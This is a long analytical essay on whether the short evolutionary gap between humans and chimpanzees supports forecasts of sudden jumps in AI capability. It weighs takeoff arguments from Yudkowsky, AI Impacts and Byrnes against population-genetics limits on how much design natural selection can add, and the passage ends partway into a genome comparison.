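# Human brain evolution and the case for sudden jumps in AI capability

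## The argument from a short evolutionary gap to a sudden jump in AI

Humans and chimpanzees descend from one population of African apes, called their last common ancestor, which split into two lines several million years ago. This ancestor was not a chimpanzee, since the chimpanzee line has evolved for as long as the human one. Chimpanzees now live in the forests and woodlands of Africa and use sticks and stones as tools, while humans number more than eight billion, farm much of the planet's land and have walked on the Moon.

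Some people who forecast the future of artificial intelligence (AI) reason that a few million years is not long for evolution, so the changes that made the human brain must have been few or simple. If such changes could turn an ape into a species that builds rockets, they argue, a small change to an AI's design might suddenly turn a mediocre system into an enormously capable one. This reasoning, called the small-change argument, matters most for takeoff, the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. If takeoff starts with a jump, people will have little time to test the new system or prepare for it.

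### How short the gap is

Geneticists date the split by counting the DNA differences between living humans and chimpanzees and dividing by the rate at which mutations build up. *Complete sequencing of ape genomes* (Yoo, Rhie and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the split happened 5.5 to 6.3 million years ago.

That kind of calculation needs a generation length, the average age of parents when their offspring are born. The article *Generation Length* reports that Langergraber and colleagues used DNA to identify chimpanzees' parents and calculated a generation length of 24.6 years, longer than earlier studies had assumed. The longer generations pushed their estimate of the human-chimpanzee split back to 7 or 8 million years ago, which fits the fossils better.

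Dividing the dates from Yoo and colleagues by a generation length of 24.6 years gives about 224,000 generations for 5.5 million years and about 256,000 for 6.3 million. The older dates give 285,000 and 325,000. These figures assume that extinct ancestors bred at the same age as living chimpanzees, which nobody can check directly. If they bred at 20, the full range becomes 275,000 to 400,000, which is still a few hundred thousand generations.

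Nervous systems are more than 500 million years old, and the human line has been separate for between one and two per cent of that time. That is a small share, but it is still long enough for 250,000 rounds of selection, which is a large number.

The most obvious change was in brain size. The philosopher Vinding (2020), in *Chimps, Humans, and AI*, puts human brains at roughly three times the size of chimpanzees' brains, while the AI theorist Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, puts the ratio at around four. According to Scientific American's *The Emergence of Intelligence*, the human cortex, the brain's wrinkled outer sheet, would cover four pages of typing paper if flattened, and a chimpanzee's would cover one.

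Inherited differences in the brain come from differences in DNA. An animal's genome is its full set of DNA, which is about three billion chemical letters long in both humans and chimpanzees. Genes, in the usual sense, are stretches of DNA that cells read to build proteins. Regulatory DNA makes no protein but controls when, where and how strongly genes are active, so a mutation there can change how a brain grows without changing the proteins it is made of. Most mutations disappear within a few generations. Natural selection occurs when carriers of a genetic variant leave more offspring than others do, which makes the variant more common. A variant reaches fixation when every member of the population has it. A new brain design in an animal is a collection of variants at or near fixation, and selection can bring only a limited number of variants to that point in a given number of generations.

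### Jumps and fast progress

*Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, defines a discontinuity as a single advance that pushes some measure of progress well above its past trend. The size of a discontinuity is the number of years it would have taken to make the same improvement at the earlier rate. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI with something like the full range of human abilities. This definition of a discontinuity is narrower and more useful than the one common in arguments about takeoff, where people often call any alarmingly quick progress "discontinuous".

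Suppose programs that play some game have improved by 10 points a year for a decade, and then a new program gains 50 points at once. That jump is a five-year discontinuity, because it equals five years of progress at the earlier rate. If the programs had been gaining 50 points a year, the same jump would equal only one year of progress and would attract little notice. In computer chess, AI Impacts finds a discontinuity of slightly over five years in the 2007 ratings. Across technology in general, jumps of more than ten years seem to be rare.

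AI Impacts excludes cases where a measure starts from zero. For example, the first scooter of a new brand raises the number of such scooters from zero to one, which is trivial but counts as infinitely many years of progress at the previous rate. The exclusion matters for human evolution because people may be tempted to say that language or technology appeared suddenly in humans and was entirely absent in apes.

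A process can also be smooth on one measure and abrupt on another. Yudkowsky's favourite illustration is the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team built in Chicago in 1942 by stacking uranium and graphite. The reaction depends on the average number of further fissions that each fission sets off. If that number is even slightly below one, the reaction dies away. In Fermi's pile it reached 1.0006, and the reaction doubled every two minutes. Adding uranium raised the number gradually, but the pile's behaviour changed abruptly once the number passed one. AI Impacts allows that something similar may have happened in human evolution, with the jump coming in the returns to intelligence rather than in intelligence itself.

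### Five premises

The small-change argument needs five claims, and different kinds of evidence bear on each.

1. The gap between humans and the last common ancestor is short. Fossils and DNA dating test this.
2. A short gap leaves room for only a few changes to the design of the brain, or only simple ones. Population genetics indicates how much selection could have done in the time. Comparisons of human and ape genomes, including extra copies of genes and altered regulatory DNA, show how much it did.
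3. Those changes produced a very large gain in ability. Brain anatomy gives some idea of what the changes did, while stone tools, fossils and ancient DNA show when abilities rose, and whether they rose all at once.
4. The gain lies in individual brains. Research on culture is the test here, because a species that stores and improves knowledge over many generations may achieve far more than its members' brains alone would suggest.
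5. AI development crosses similar ground. No bone or gene can settle that. The evidence is in how engineers improve AI, compared with how selection improves animals, and in the record of AI progress so far.

Nobody seriously disputes that the gap is short in years, but inferring a simple change from a short gap is a problem because "simple" can mean at least two things. The change might have taken few mutations, or it might be an idea that a person could write down in a page. A change can easily be simple in one sense but not the other. One mutation in a gene that acts early in development can have complicated effects throughout the brain, while a thousand mutations might each slightly alter the size of the same existing structure. The number of differences between genomes therefore cannot alone show how complicated the difference in design is.

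Even a change that is simple in both senses might not surprise AI developers. In an Alignment Forum discussion, *Are there simple changes to chimps (or other animals)*, one participant agrees that simple changes would make chimpanzees better at accumulating culture, since humans could hardly have evolved otherwise. For AI, the participant thinks the important question is whether developers would overlook such changes until late. The argument for a sudden jump then depends more on the claim that AI development will follow a similar path to evolution. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, disputes that claim for a different reason. He argues that evolution was never selecting for technology, while AI developers aim at useful ability from the start.

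It matters just as much whether the gain was in individual ability or in shared knowledge. If most of the difference between a human and a chimpanzee comes from what other humans have already worked out, a short period of brain evolution may have produced only a moderate improvement in the individual. AI Impacts raises this possibility. It currently finds the argument for a sudden jump weak, but lists several facts that would change its mind, including how much of human success individual ability can explain.

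### A new algorithm, a bigger brain or a threshold

People who make the small-change argument do not all have the same change in mind.

Some think humans gained a new algorithm, a method of processing information that other apes lack. Under the label "one algorithm", AI Impacts describes the argument that if intelligence rests on one simple and valuable idea, inventors will reach it in very few large steps, perhaps just one. People cite the apparent speed of human evolution as one reason to think intelligence is like this. A Scientific American article gives a version by a scientist with no interest in AI, who proposes that human intelligence came mainly from refining one specialisation of the brain, shared by language, the planning of hand movements, music and dance. On this account, that refinement may explain a burst of creativity about 50,000 years ago in people who had looked modern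 for much longer. AI Impacts replies to the general argument by noting that people have invented many simple things without causing jumps, so simplicity alone is a poor reason to expect one.

Others attribute the human advantage to brain size. If humans differ from other apes mainly in having three or four times as much brain, then extra size must increase ability enormously, and a merely decent AI might become brilliant with more hardware. This version requires no new idea, but it does require developers to have left the cheap option of adding hardware until late. AI Impacts doubts that they would, because if hardware gave outsized gains, AI at any given level would already be using a great deal of it.

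In the threshold version of the argument, the brain improved gradually until the improvements added up to an ability, such as open-ended language, that changed how useful its other abilities were. Even if this took thousands of small changes, the result would still look sudden on an evolutionary timescale. Proof that human evolution involved a great many genetic changes would therefore weaken the case for a single new algorithm but have little effect on the threshold version.

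Vinding raises a different objection to the threshold. He argues that the human leap was from having almost no cumulative technology to having some, which can happen only once. He adds that the leap came long after the human and chimpanzee lines split, which weakens the link between the leap and the short evolutionary gap.

Evidence about whether the human brain is special will support one version of the argument for a sudden jump and weaken another. The more closely the human brain resembles an enlarged ape brain, the more likely it is that human abilities came from its size rather than from some new mechanism.

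### What Yudkowsky claimed

Critics most often have Yudkowsky in mind, but he has never quite claimed that one small change made humans. In November 2008, in *Cascades, Cycles, Insight*, he wrote of the lead over chimpanzees that "it wasn't one optimization". He guessed that there was a cascade, in which apes who modelled one another's minds got better at modelling their own, which helped language develop, which made politics possible, which rewarded wit, and so on. He admitted that the order was also a guess. A week later, in *Hard Takeoff*, he wrote that the gap between humans and chimpanzees "lightly suggests" a critical threshold, where a machine becomes far more powerful once it has the last necessary component. He said "lightly" because the time since the two species split is enough for a good deal of complex adaptation, and because the comparison might not apply to AI that human programmers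 build.

Yudkowsky makes the longer case in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, where he argues that most of the difference between humans and chimpanzees is "almost certainly algorithmic". He reasons that organ size can change quickly under strong selection, so if enlarging the brain of *Australopithecus*, an early upright-walking relative of humans, were enough to produce a person, evolution would probably have done so much sooner.

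Yudkowsky does draw one inference from brain size, based on energy use. The human brain uses about a fifth of the body's energy. Suppose a mutation allowed the same thinking on 19 per cent. If more thinking would bring little extra benefit, the brain should shrink over the generations, leaving energy for other organs. But brains grew in the human line, so he infers that better algorithms must have made additional brain tissue more worth having, much as cheaper lighting can lead people to spend more on light. This seems right qualitatively, though Yudkowsky concedes that it gives very little information about how large the returns were.

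His central claim is that the returns to selection did not diminish, meaning that each further improvement did not require much more selection than the last. He counts 3.2 million years from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, and 1.8 million from *Homo erectus* to modern humans. If improvements had been getting steeply harder, the second stretch should have taken far longer. He anticipates the objection that these three species are arbitrary markers, and answers that brain sizes, tools and throat anatomy appear to have advanced at a steady or somewhat increasing rate. That answer is weak, because nobody has a unit for cognitive improvement, and we don't know how much ability a given rise in brain volume represents.

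He also argues from the lack of rivals. If progress had become steadily harder for the leading species, others should have had time to catch up, and humans would now share the world with near-equals. Humans did share it with near-equals for a long time. Neanderthals, who have since died out, had brains at least as large as ours. Only one clever species may be left simply because clever species drive out their competitors.

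Yudkowsky uses the phrase "a few hundred thousand generations" when explaining why human and chimpanzee brains look so alike, even though selection on the human brain was probably intense. Complex machinery has to evolve in sequence, because a variant that helps only in the presence of another variant gains nothing until the other is common. A short gap therefore limits the depth of new machinery. But he also thinks that stronger selection could have produced a great deal of improvement in the time available. Humans could then be vastly smarter than chimpanzees because a lot of selection took place, "rather than small amounts of optimization yielding huge returns". This is close to the opposite of the popular version of the argument, in which a small change to the brain produced a large gain in intelligence.

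Yudkowsky then argues for a fast takeoff by adding a feedback loop. Selection was an external process acting on hominid brains, and steady pressure produced steady gains. An AI that can improve its own algorithms would use its gains to make further gains, so it would improve faster and faster. This argument does not require a single decisive change in human evolution. Strictly, it does not require a discontinuity in AI progress either, because, as AI Impacts points out, each cycle of such a loop is only a little faster than the one before. Evidence that human brain evolution took thousands of genetic changes would not undermine the argument, but evidence that each improvement was much harder than the last would seriously weaken it.

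Yudkowsky also considers the objection Vinding would later make, that the human advantage may have come from crossing a couple of thresholds once, by learning to pass on knowledge and to grasp abstractions, and that no such thresholds may remain. He accepts that humans crossed thresholds, but he finds it hard to believe that such a young species has already gained nearly everything it can from them. He also doubts that all the large thresholds have been crossed, since an AI might expand onto new hardware or rewrite its own code. This is a fair reason to think that further thresholds exist, but it doesn't show how near they are, or whether an AI would cross one in a week or over twenty years.

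### Restatements in 2025 and 2026

Yudkowsky returned to the comparison with chimpanzees in the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his 2025 book with Nate Soares. The supplement's page *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?* clearly states the threshold version of the argument. Human and chimpanzee brains have the same parts, they write, and humans have no extra module for engineering. The wiring differs somewhat and the human prefrontal cortex is more developed, but the main difference in gross anatomy is that human brains are three or four times larger. Brains in the human line grew and improved step by step, and that was enough to open an enormous gap between humans and chimpanzees.

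In 2013, Yudkowsky wrote that the size ratio told us very little. Here Yudkowsky and Soares put size first, describing the human brain as "a larger and slightly upgraded version of the same hardware". They do not claim to know what the threshold was. The possibilities they mention are communication, abstraction, some mixture of abilities that all had to be good enough, or a factor nobody has thought of. They allow that language and science may not work as thresholds for AI, since AI systems have had some knowledge of both from the start. They suggest that the missing piece might instead be better long-term memory, or that a model three or four times larger might be enough.

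That last possibility looks less striking beside the figures in Yudkowsky and Soares's own notes. OpenAI's GPT-2 had about 1.5 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, and an unofficial estimate gives GPT-4 about 1.8 trillion. That is a 1,200-fold increase, or roughly five successive fourfold increases. If one more fourfold increase is to have the effect it supposedly had in apes, the model must already be close to a threshold. Yudkowsky and Soares say that nobody knows how close current models are. Their wider case doesn't depend on a sudden jump, because they expect AI that surpasses humans to be lethal whether it arrives quickly or slowly. They treat the chance of a threshold mainly as a reason to act early.

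Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies the brain's algorithms, defends the boldest form of the new-algorithm version. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), he predicts that someone will discover a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" that large language models, the technology behind today's chatbots, lack. He guesses that once a system built on that core does anything impressive, getting it to superintelligence will take 0 to 30 person-years of research and at most two years, and could happen within a single training run. He expects the computing to fit on something like one gaming graphics card. Unlike Yudkowsky, he puts little weight on AI improving itself. He argues that by the time an AI is good enough at AI research for that to matter, it will be good at everything else too, and the important jump will already have happened. In a note added in July 2026, he attributes the long run of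 gradual algorithmic gains in language models to features that a brain-like AI would not share.

Much of this depends on language models stalling, and they have not stalled so far. But Byrnes's test is demanding, since it requires an AI that can found a company and grow it to a billion dollars a year in revenue without human help.

Even a simple idea can take a long time to develop. A reader commenting on Byrnes's *Foom and Doom 1* on the Alignment Forum observed that a 30-page guide could convey the core of modern language models, but that getting to them still took many years of research.

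Byrnes offers the brain as proof that the core exists. The brain's design has to fit in the genome, which holds only about 750 megabytes (three billion letters at two bits each). In a discussion of *Neuroscience basics for LessWrongians*, a post on the forum LessWrong, a reader with a background in the life sciences warned against dismissing most of that as junk, because regulatory DNA can control genes hundreds of thousands of letters away. But even if the human design is compact, the chimpanzee's is too, since its genome is about the same length. Byrnes believes the crucial ingredient is the cortex, which he describes as a more or less uniform learning algorithm. Chimpanzees and mice also have a cortex with the same basic layers. If he is right about the cortex, the algorithm is far older than the split between humans and chimpanzees, and something else has to explain why only humans went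 to the Moon.

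## How much design selection can add in a few hundred thousand generations

The second premise of the small-change argument is that a short gap leaves room for only a few changes to the brain, or only simple ones. Whether this is true depends on how fast natural selection works, which population geneticists have been calculating since the 1920s. Their results put a fairly tight limit on how many changes can build on one another, but a much looser limit on how many can happen at the same time. Estimates of the second limit differ by a factor of more than a hundred.

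With chimpanzee-length generations, the dates from Yoo and colleagues put the human-chimpanzee split about 240,000 generations ago.

### One beneficial mutation

A new mutation begins in a single individual, so even a helpful one usually disappears by chance. Its only carrier may die young, or may have children who all inherit the other copy of the gene. Geneticists call the size of the advantage s, which is 0.03 if carriers have on average 1.03 times as many children as non-carriers. In a large population, the chance that a helpful new mutation spreads to everyone is about 2s. A mutation with a 3 per cent advantage, which is large, therefore disappears about 94 times out of 100.

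In 1927 J. B. S. Haldane, one of the founders of population genetics, calculated the chance that a new beneficial mutation survives. Suppose each carrier leaves a random number of carrier offspring, averaging 1 + s, where s is the mutation's advantage, and let p be the chance that the mutation never dies out. The mutation dies out only if the lines descending from all of those offspring die out. If the number of offspring follows a Poisson distribution, then 1 − p = e^(−(1+s)p), and when s is small the solution is close to p = 2s. Population size doesn't appear in the result because nearly all the risk of extinction comes early, while there are few carriers. Once a few hundred individuals carry a variant with a 3 per cent advantage, it is very unlikely to die out by chance.

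A mutation that survives this stage still has to spread. In a population of N individuals, the ratio of carriers to non-carriers starts at about 1 to N and has to reach about N to 1, an N²-fold increase. The ratio grows by a factor of 1 + s each generation, so fixation takes about 2 ln(N)/s generations, where ln is the natural logarithm. Yudkowsky's *Evolutions Are Stupid (But Work Anyway)* (2007) works through several cases. With N = 500,000 and a 3 per cent advantage (s = 0.03), ln(N) is about 13.1 and fixation takes about 875 generations, or 21,500 years at the chimpanzee generation length. Cutting the population to 100,000 only reduces this to 768 generations. The size of the advantage matters much more. A mutation with a 1 per cent advantage in a population of a million takes 2,763 generations.

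The wait for the right mutation can be longer than the time it takes to spread. Yudkowsky assumes one copying error per 100 million DNA letters per generation. In a population of a million, any particular letter then mutates about once every 100 generations. If a mutation has a 6 per cent chance of spreading each time it appears, it must arise about 17 times on average before it succeeds, which takes 1,700 generations. For human ancestors, geneticists often use a much smaller population of about 10,000 breeding individuals. By the same arithmetic, one particular mutation would need around 170,000 generations to appear and succeed, or about half that if we count both copies of the genome each individual carries.

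Evolution in such a small population can't depend much on any particular mutation. It goes much faster for a polygenic trait, one shaped by many genetic variants of small effect, because many different mutations will push the trait in the right direction.

### Changes that depend on other changes

Most helpful variants can spread through a population at the same time as many others. When animals make eggs and sperm, they shuffle the DNA they got from their two parents. This process, called recombination, can bring together helpful variants that arose in different individuals. If variants had to spread one at a time, and each took 875 generations, 240,000 generations would be enough for 274 of them.

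The exception is a variant that only works alongside another. In Yudkowsky's example, variant B gives a 5 per cent advantage, but only to animals that also carry variant A. While only 1 per cent of the population has A, B's average advantage is 0.05 per cent and its chance of fixation is 0.1 per cent. Once everyone has A, B's chance rises to 10 per cent. A later variant may then improve A in a way that depends on B. Repeating this many times produces a mechanism whose parts all depend on one another, even though every step was an improvement when it happened.

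Yudkowsky allows about a thousand generations for each step, which gives 240 steps in a row since the split. This is too strict in one respect, since B can start spreading before A is universal. In the 875-generation case, half the population carries A after about 437 generations, and B then has an average advantage of 2.5 per cent. But advantages of 3 or 5 per cent are unusually large. At 0.3 per cent, each step takes ten times as long, which leaves time for only 27 in strict sequence. A few dozen to a few hundred dependent steps seems a reasonable range, and waiting for suitable mutations would lower it.

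Yudkowsky describes complex machinery in a sexual species as "a deep, still pool of complexity, with a surface froth" of independent improvements. Stronger selection on intelligence would produce more of these improvements, and produce them faster, but would do much less to add complex machinery.

The premise is partly right, because a few hundred thousand generations are too few to build an organ as intricate as the cortex from nothing. But they may be enough for thousands of adjustments to the cortex that apes already had.

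### Worden's speed limit

The number of variants that can spread at once is also limited, because selection works through differences in who breeds. In *No Speed Limit For Evolution*, Tyler summarises Haldane's version of the problem, which is that breeders struggle to select for many qualities at once. The animals with the best coats are seldom the ones with the best legs, so a breeder who insists on both has to discard many animals.

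Later researchers expressed this in bits. One bit is the information needed to halve a set of equally likely possibilities. The design information in a genome or body is the number of bits by which selection has narrowed its possible forms, compared with chance. In 1961, the Japanese population geneticist Motoo Kimura calculated that a species could gain at most about one bit in the time its population takes to double.

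Worden (2022), in *A Speed Limit for Evolution*, restates and defends a similar limit that he first published in 1995. He measures information in bodies and behaviour rather than in DNA sequences. If half of a species has blue eyes and half has brown, and selection makes all of them blue-eyed, the species has gained one bit. It also gains one bit if the variation in its members' weights around an average of 50 kilograms shrinks from 10 kilograms to 5.

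His limit is easy to derive for organisms that inherit everything from one parent. Suppose every two individuals produce n offspring between them. In a stable population, only two of the n survive to breed on average, so selection can multiply a favoured type's share by at most n/2 per generation. A type that makes up one in 2^b of the population by chance has to double b times before it is universal. That takes at least b/log₂(n/2) generations, so the species gains at most log₂(n/2) bits per generation. With four offspring per pair the limit is one bit, and with 16 it is three. The limit rises slowly with more offspring, and ten bits would require 2,048 per pair.

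Real selection falls well short of this. Worden imagines a new sense organ that takes 40 bits to specify and evolves in ten stages of four bits, each raising the number of offspring by 2 per cent. At each stage, about one individual in 16 has the right combination by chance, and that type takes about 130 generations to make up half the population. The whole organ therefore takes 1,300 generations, at an average of 0.03 bits per generation. However, the example assumes that the species improves only one thing at a time, which is the point in dispute.

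Worden assumes, for illustration, that selection can add a tenth of a bit per generation to a brain's design. Over the 100 million or so generations since complex brains appeared, that limits any animal's brain design to 10 million bits, a little more than a megabyte. The human brain has been growing rapidly for only about two million years, so he concludes that at most a few per cent of its design is new, and that humans mainly have more circuits of the kinds other primates have. In *The evolution of language by sexual selection* (2022), he estimates that the human brain has gained a few kilobytes of new design since language began.

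He equates two million years with 10,000 generations, which is clearly wrong because each generation would be 200 years long. At 25 years per generation, the number is 80,000. One bit per generation would then give 10 kilobytes and a tenth of a bit would give one kilobyte, so his limit still implies about "a few kilobytes".

The limit itself is less secure. Worden concedes that his 1995 mathematics was not rigorous, particularly in extending the result to sexual reproduction. Tyler points out that Worden also ignores selection among sperm, which can remove variants before any offspring exist, and so without any of the deaths Worden counts. It is hard to say how much difference this makes, but recombination is a much bigger problem for the limit.

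### Why one death can count many times

Yudkowsky encountered that problem by accident in *Natural Selection’s Speed Limit and Complexity Bound* (2007), where he adopted the limit of one bit per generation for mammals and tried to calculate how much information selection can protect from copying errors. He reasoned that removing each harmful mutation requires one death and that a species can sustain about one such death per generation. With one copying error per 100 million DNA letters, he concluded, selection can maintain at most 100 million meaningful letters, or 25 megabytes at two bits per letter.

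Yudkowsky then wrote a short program to check his argument, and its results didn't match the argument. Wei Dai, a programmer, rewrote the program and reported that the amount of information a population could maintain scaled with the inverse square of the mutation rate. Halving the mutation rate would therefore quadruple the information, not just double it as Yudkowsky had argued. Yudkowsky added a warning to the post and withdrew his 25-megabyte figure. He kept the rough figure of one bit per generation, reasoning that we don't see species gaining thousands of bits at a time.

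A later summary of the discussion by Yudkowsky, *Speed Limit and Complexity Bound For Evolution (post summary)*, identifies the likely mistake. Even if each harmful mutation eventually causes one death, a single death can remove many mutations, because the animals that die tend to have more of them than average. Suppose the average animal has 10,000 harmful mutations and mating is random. The number then varies by about 100 from one animal to the next, so when the half of the population with the most mutations dies, the average falls by close to 100.

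The same effect works for improvements. David MacKay, a Cambridge physicist, analysed it in 1999 in a simple model where a genome has G sites, each with a good or a bad version, and an individual's fitness is the number of good ones. If a million sites are set at random, the average individual has 500,000 good versions, with a standard deviation of 500. If only the fitter half survives to breed, the survivors average about 400 more good versions than the whole population did. Recombination then reshuffles their genomes and restores most of the lost variety, so the next generation can gain another 300 or so. The gain per generation is proportional to the square root of G. MacKay found that without recombination, the population gains only about one bit per generation.

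The gain is still real if we ignore the number of sites and measure only how unlikely the result would be by chance. After ten generations, the average is more than six standard deviations above its starting point, a level that fewer than one random genome in a billion would reach. If each generation had gained only one bit, one random genome in 1,024 would reach the final level.

Worden replies that MacKay's model is too unrealistic to apply to any living species. Proteins work by folding into shapes, and nobody can steadily improve a protein by swapping one DNA letter after another without regard to the rest. A chain of chemical reactions in a cell fails if a single enzyme fails, so the contributions of different genes multiply. In a brain, nerve cells of one type have to connect to the right other types. Worden says that in all these cases a better design needs a particular combination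 of parts, not just more good parts.

Interactions like these can slow evolution down. Peck and Waxman (2025), in *How can we measure the information created by natural selection?*, describe results from a standard model in which a population starts with a random genome and evolves until no single change would help. If sites don't interact, selection eventually gets every letter right, after changing about 75 per cent of them. If every site affects every other, a genome of five million letters gets stuck after about 17 beneficial changes, with nearly all of it still random, although changing any one letter would do harm. Real organisms lie between these extremes, and Peck and Waxman note that interactions between sites are everywhere in living things.

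But MacKay assumed only that many small changes are available at any one time and that their effects roughly add up, which does not require the whole genome to be additive. This assumption fails badly for a protein evolving from nothing, but it is quite reasonable for a trait like body height or brain size, where thousands of variants each make a slight difference. It also matters little if the effects multiply, because when each variant changes fitness by a fraction of a per cent, multiplying the effects gives nearly the same answer as adding them. Worden's objection is strong only where a variant helps in combination with some genes and is useless or harmful with others, as with Yudkowsky's variant B. Something like MacKay's rate may apply to adjusting the machinery that apes already had, though the rate probably does not apply to new machinery.

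### A newer and looser limit

Hledík, Barton and Tkačik (2022), in *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution*, proved a general limit on the information a population can accumulate through selection, which does not depend on how genes combine. They measure this information, in bits, by comparing the probabilities of outcomes under selection with those for the same population changing only through mutation and chance. If two variants at a site would be equally likely without selection, and selection makes one of them certain, that is one bit. Raising one variant's probability from 50 to 67 per cent adds a little under a tenth of a bit.

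They found that a population can gain at most k·N·⟨C⟩ bits per generation. N is the population size, and k is 1 for asexual species and 2 for sexual species in which selection acts on both parents. C measures how unequal individuals are in their prospects of reproducing, and ⟨C⟩ is its expected value. C is the sum, over all genotypes, of each genotype's share of the population times w·log₂(w), where w is the genotype's relative fitness.

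Suppose only the fitter half of a population breeds. Those individuals have a relative fitness of 2, so C is 0.5 × 2 × 1, or one bit, which is the one bit per generation in the older limits. But in a sexual species, each of N offspring has two parents, and selection affects who fills each of those 2N places. Hledík and colleagues allow one bit for each place, so their limit is 2N times as high.

Selection can reach such rates only if it acts weakly on each variant. A variant with one carrier in a population of N has a 1 in N chance of spreading to the whole population by luck. The surest way to spread it is to let only the carrier breed, which takes one generation. Hledík and colleagues calculate that this yields only one bit per unit of C. A very slight advantage yields up to N bits per unit, but far fewer bits in total from that variant.

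Only a variant's final outcome counts as information. Strong selection also makes the variant spread much faster than it would by chance, and most of the difference in breeding success goes into that speed. Weak selection changes only the odds of the outcome and leaves the timing mostly to chance. The older limits were so low partly because their models left out chance.

Weak selection can maintain a substantial amount of information when it acts on many sites. Hledík and colleagues simulated 40 individuals with 1,000 sites affecting one trait, where each good variant raised fitness by 1 per cent. In so small a population, chance nearly overwhelms an advantage of that size. Each site held only 0.088 bits, and selection would have been hard to detect at any one of them. Together the sites held 88 bits, which the population maintained while its members differed very little in fitness. Fitness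 was multiplicative, as Worden says it should be.

### From kilobytes to megabytes

These limits allow very different amounts of information to have accumulated since humans and chimpanzees split. At one bit per generation, the 240,000 generations since then allow 240,000 bits, or 30 kilobytes.

This calculation of the newer limit assumes a population of 10,000, k = 2 and a variance in relative fitness of 0.01, so individuals' expected numbers of offspring typically differ from the average by about 10 per cent. When selection is weak, C is approximately the variance divided by 2 ln(2), or 0.0072 bits. Multiplying by 20,000 gives 144 bits per generation. Over 240,000 generations, the limit is about 35 million bits, or a little over 4 megabytes.

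| Assumption | Bits per generation | Total over 240,000 generations |
|---|---|---|
| Worden's 40-bit sense organ, evolving in stages | 0.03 | 0.9 kilobytes |
| Worden's illustrative figure for brains | 0.1 | 3 kilobytes |
| One bit for the whole organism | 1 | 30 kilobytes |
| Hledík and colleagues' limit, fitness variance 0.01 | 144 | 4 megabytes |
| Hledík and colleagues' limit, C = 0.03 | 600 | 18 megabytes |

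The last row uses a value of C from an example by Hledík and colleagues, in which a species gains information equal to a tenth of the human genome in about a million generations. They add that this is unlikely to have happened, since some selection was probably strong and inefficient, and selection that changes direction can undo its earlier effects. The ceiling is also proportional to the assumed fitness variance, which nobody can measure in extinct apes. With a variance of 0.001, a ceiling of 4 megabytes falls to about 430 kilobytes.

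Peck and Waxman estimate that 49 megabytes would hold the text of about 80 average-length English books. At that rate, 4 megabytes would hold about seven books, and 30 kilobytes would hold a twentieth of one.

The totals in the last three rows of the table are upper limits for the whole organism. The legs, hands, skin, gut and immune defences of the human line also changed during those generations, and much of the selection in any species removes new harmful mutations. If a tenth of the new information went to the brain, the limits of 30 kilobytes and 4 megabytes would fall to 3 kilobytes and about 430 kilobytes, and the true amount could be far below either.

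I don't put much weight on the lower ceiling. MacKay and Hledík and colleagues have shown that sexual species can exceed one bit per generation, and they are most likely to do so in polygenic traits. But nobody has shown that human ancestors came anywhere near 144 bits per generation. The mathematics is consistent with both a small difference in design and a fairly large one, so the short gap does not establish that the difference was simple.

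### Selection in practice

Breeding experiments give some idea of what selection can achieve with real genomes. In 1896, plant breeders at the University of Illinois began selecting maize for oily kernels. In about 100 generations they raised the oil content from roughly 5 per cent to roughly 20, well beyond anything in the original plants. Many variants of small effect contributed. MacKay's model describes this kind of change, in which selection pushes one trait far outside its old range by acting on many sites at once. The breeders did not produce a new organ, and they selected more consistently than nature usually does.

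The human brain grew slowly by comparison. The standard deviation of human brain volume is about 10 per cent of the average. If the last common ancestor had a brain about the size of a chimpanzee's, the threefold increase since then equals 11 to 12 successive increases of 10 per cent, or about one every 20,000 generations. The maize breeders produced a larger proportional change in a two-thousandth as many generations.

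Growth was not perfectly steady. *Evolving a Field* (2026), an article on theory in the study of human evolution, considers whether brain size in the genus *Homo* rose too fast for standard evolutionary theory to explain. It cites Gingerich's analysis of skull volumes from the past two million years, which found two periods of strong, sustained increase. The article acknowledges that the rates look rapid but cautions against relying on that impression without a model of how fast a trait should change.

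The breeding comparison raises the question of why brains didn't grow faster. Obvious candidates are the food they require and the difficulty of giving birth to babies with large heads. Ordinary selection on small variants could have tripled brain size in far fewer than 240,000 generations, so the increase does not require a special mutation or a new principle of brain design.

### Small changes with large effects

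Selection can add only a limited amount of information to the genome, but a small amount can have a large effect. Worden imagines a gene that stops moles' eyes from developing but leaves the DNA for building them intact. If the moles' descendants moved above ground, a change to that one gene could restore a complex organ within a few generations. Worden treats this as a short-term exception to his limit, since the species is recovering old design and inventing very little. But many useful changes to a brain might similarly use existing machinery at a different time, in a different place or in a larger amount.

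Worden is more critical of a 2014 proposal by Bolhuis, Chomsky and colleagues, who suggested that human language depends on a single new mental operation called merge. Merge combines two elements, such as words, into a unit that can be combined with others, so people can build an unlimited number of sentences. Bolhuis and his colleagues think merge appeared in one event less than 200,000 years ago, after a fairly minor change to the brain, which makes their proposal close to a pure form of the small-change argument.

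Worden argues that such an event was too improbable, but on his own assumptions the necessary design should have turned up by chance about four times in 200,000 years. If merge needed 24 bits of new design, the chance of one person having all of them by luck is 1 in 2²⁴. With a breeding population of about 10,000, the chance that anybody has them is roughly 1 in 2,000 per generation, and 200,000 years contain about 8,000 generations. Worden says we can safely dismiss any account that needs an event with odds below one in a billion, but these odds are far higher. The combination might well have died out by chance each time it appeared.

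His other objection is that fewer than 24 bits would be remarkably little new brain design for something as important to humans as merge. It would be, but people who make the small-change argument believe just that, and the mathematics of selection doesn't rule it out. Bits measure how unlikely a change was to arise by chance, not how much it affects the animal, so a change of only a few bits can have a large effect.

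## How many genetic changes separate humans from chimpanzees

The human and chimpanzee genomes differ at tens of millions of places. Most of these differences have little or no effect, and geneticists have found it much easier to count them than to identify the ones that matter. Mathematically, selection could have added anywhere from a few kilobytes to a few megabytes of functional genetic information since the two species split.

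### What the 1 per cent leaves out

The best-known source for the figure of about 1 per cent is the first draft of the chimpanzee genome. The Chimpanzee Sequencing and Analysis Consortium (2005), in *Initial sequence of the chimpanzee genome and comparison with the human genome*, lined up 2.4 billion letters of human and chimpanzee DNA and found that 1.23 per cent of them differed. Some of those letters also vary among humans or among chimpanzees, so the fixed difference between the species is 1.06 per cent or less. The consortium catalogued about 35 million single-letter differences and 5 million insertions and deletions, which are places where one genome has a stretch of DNA that the other lacks.

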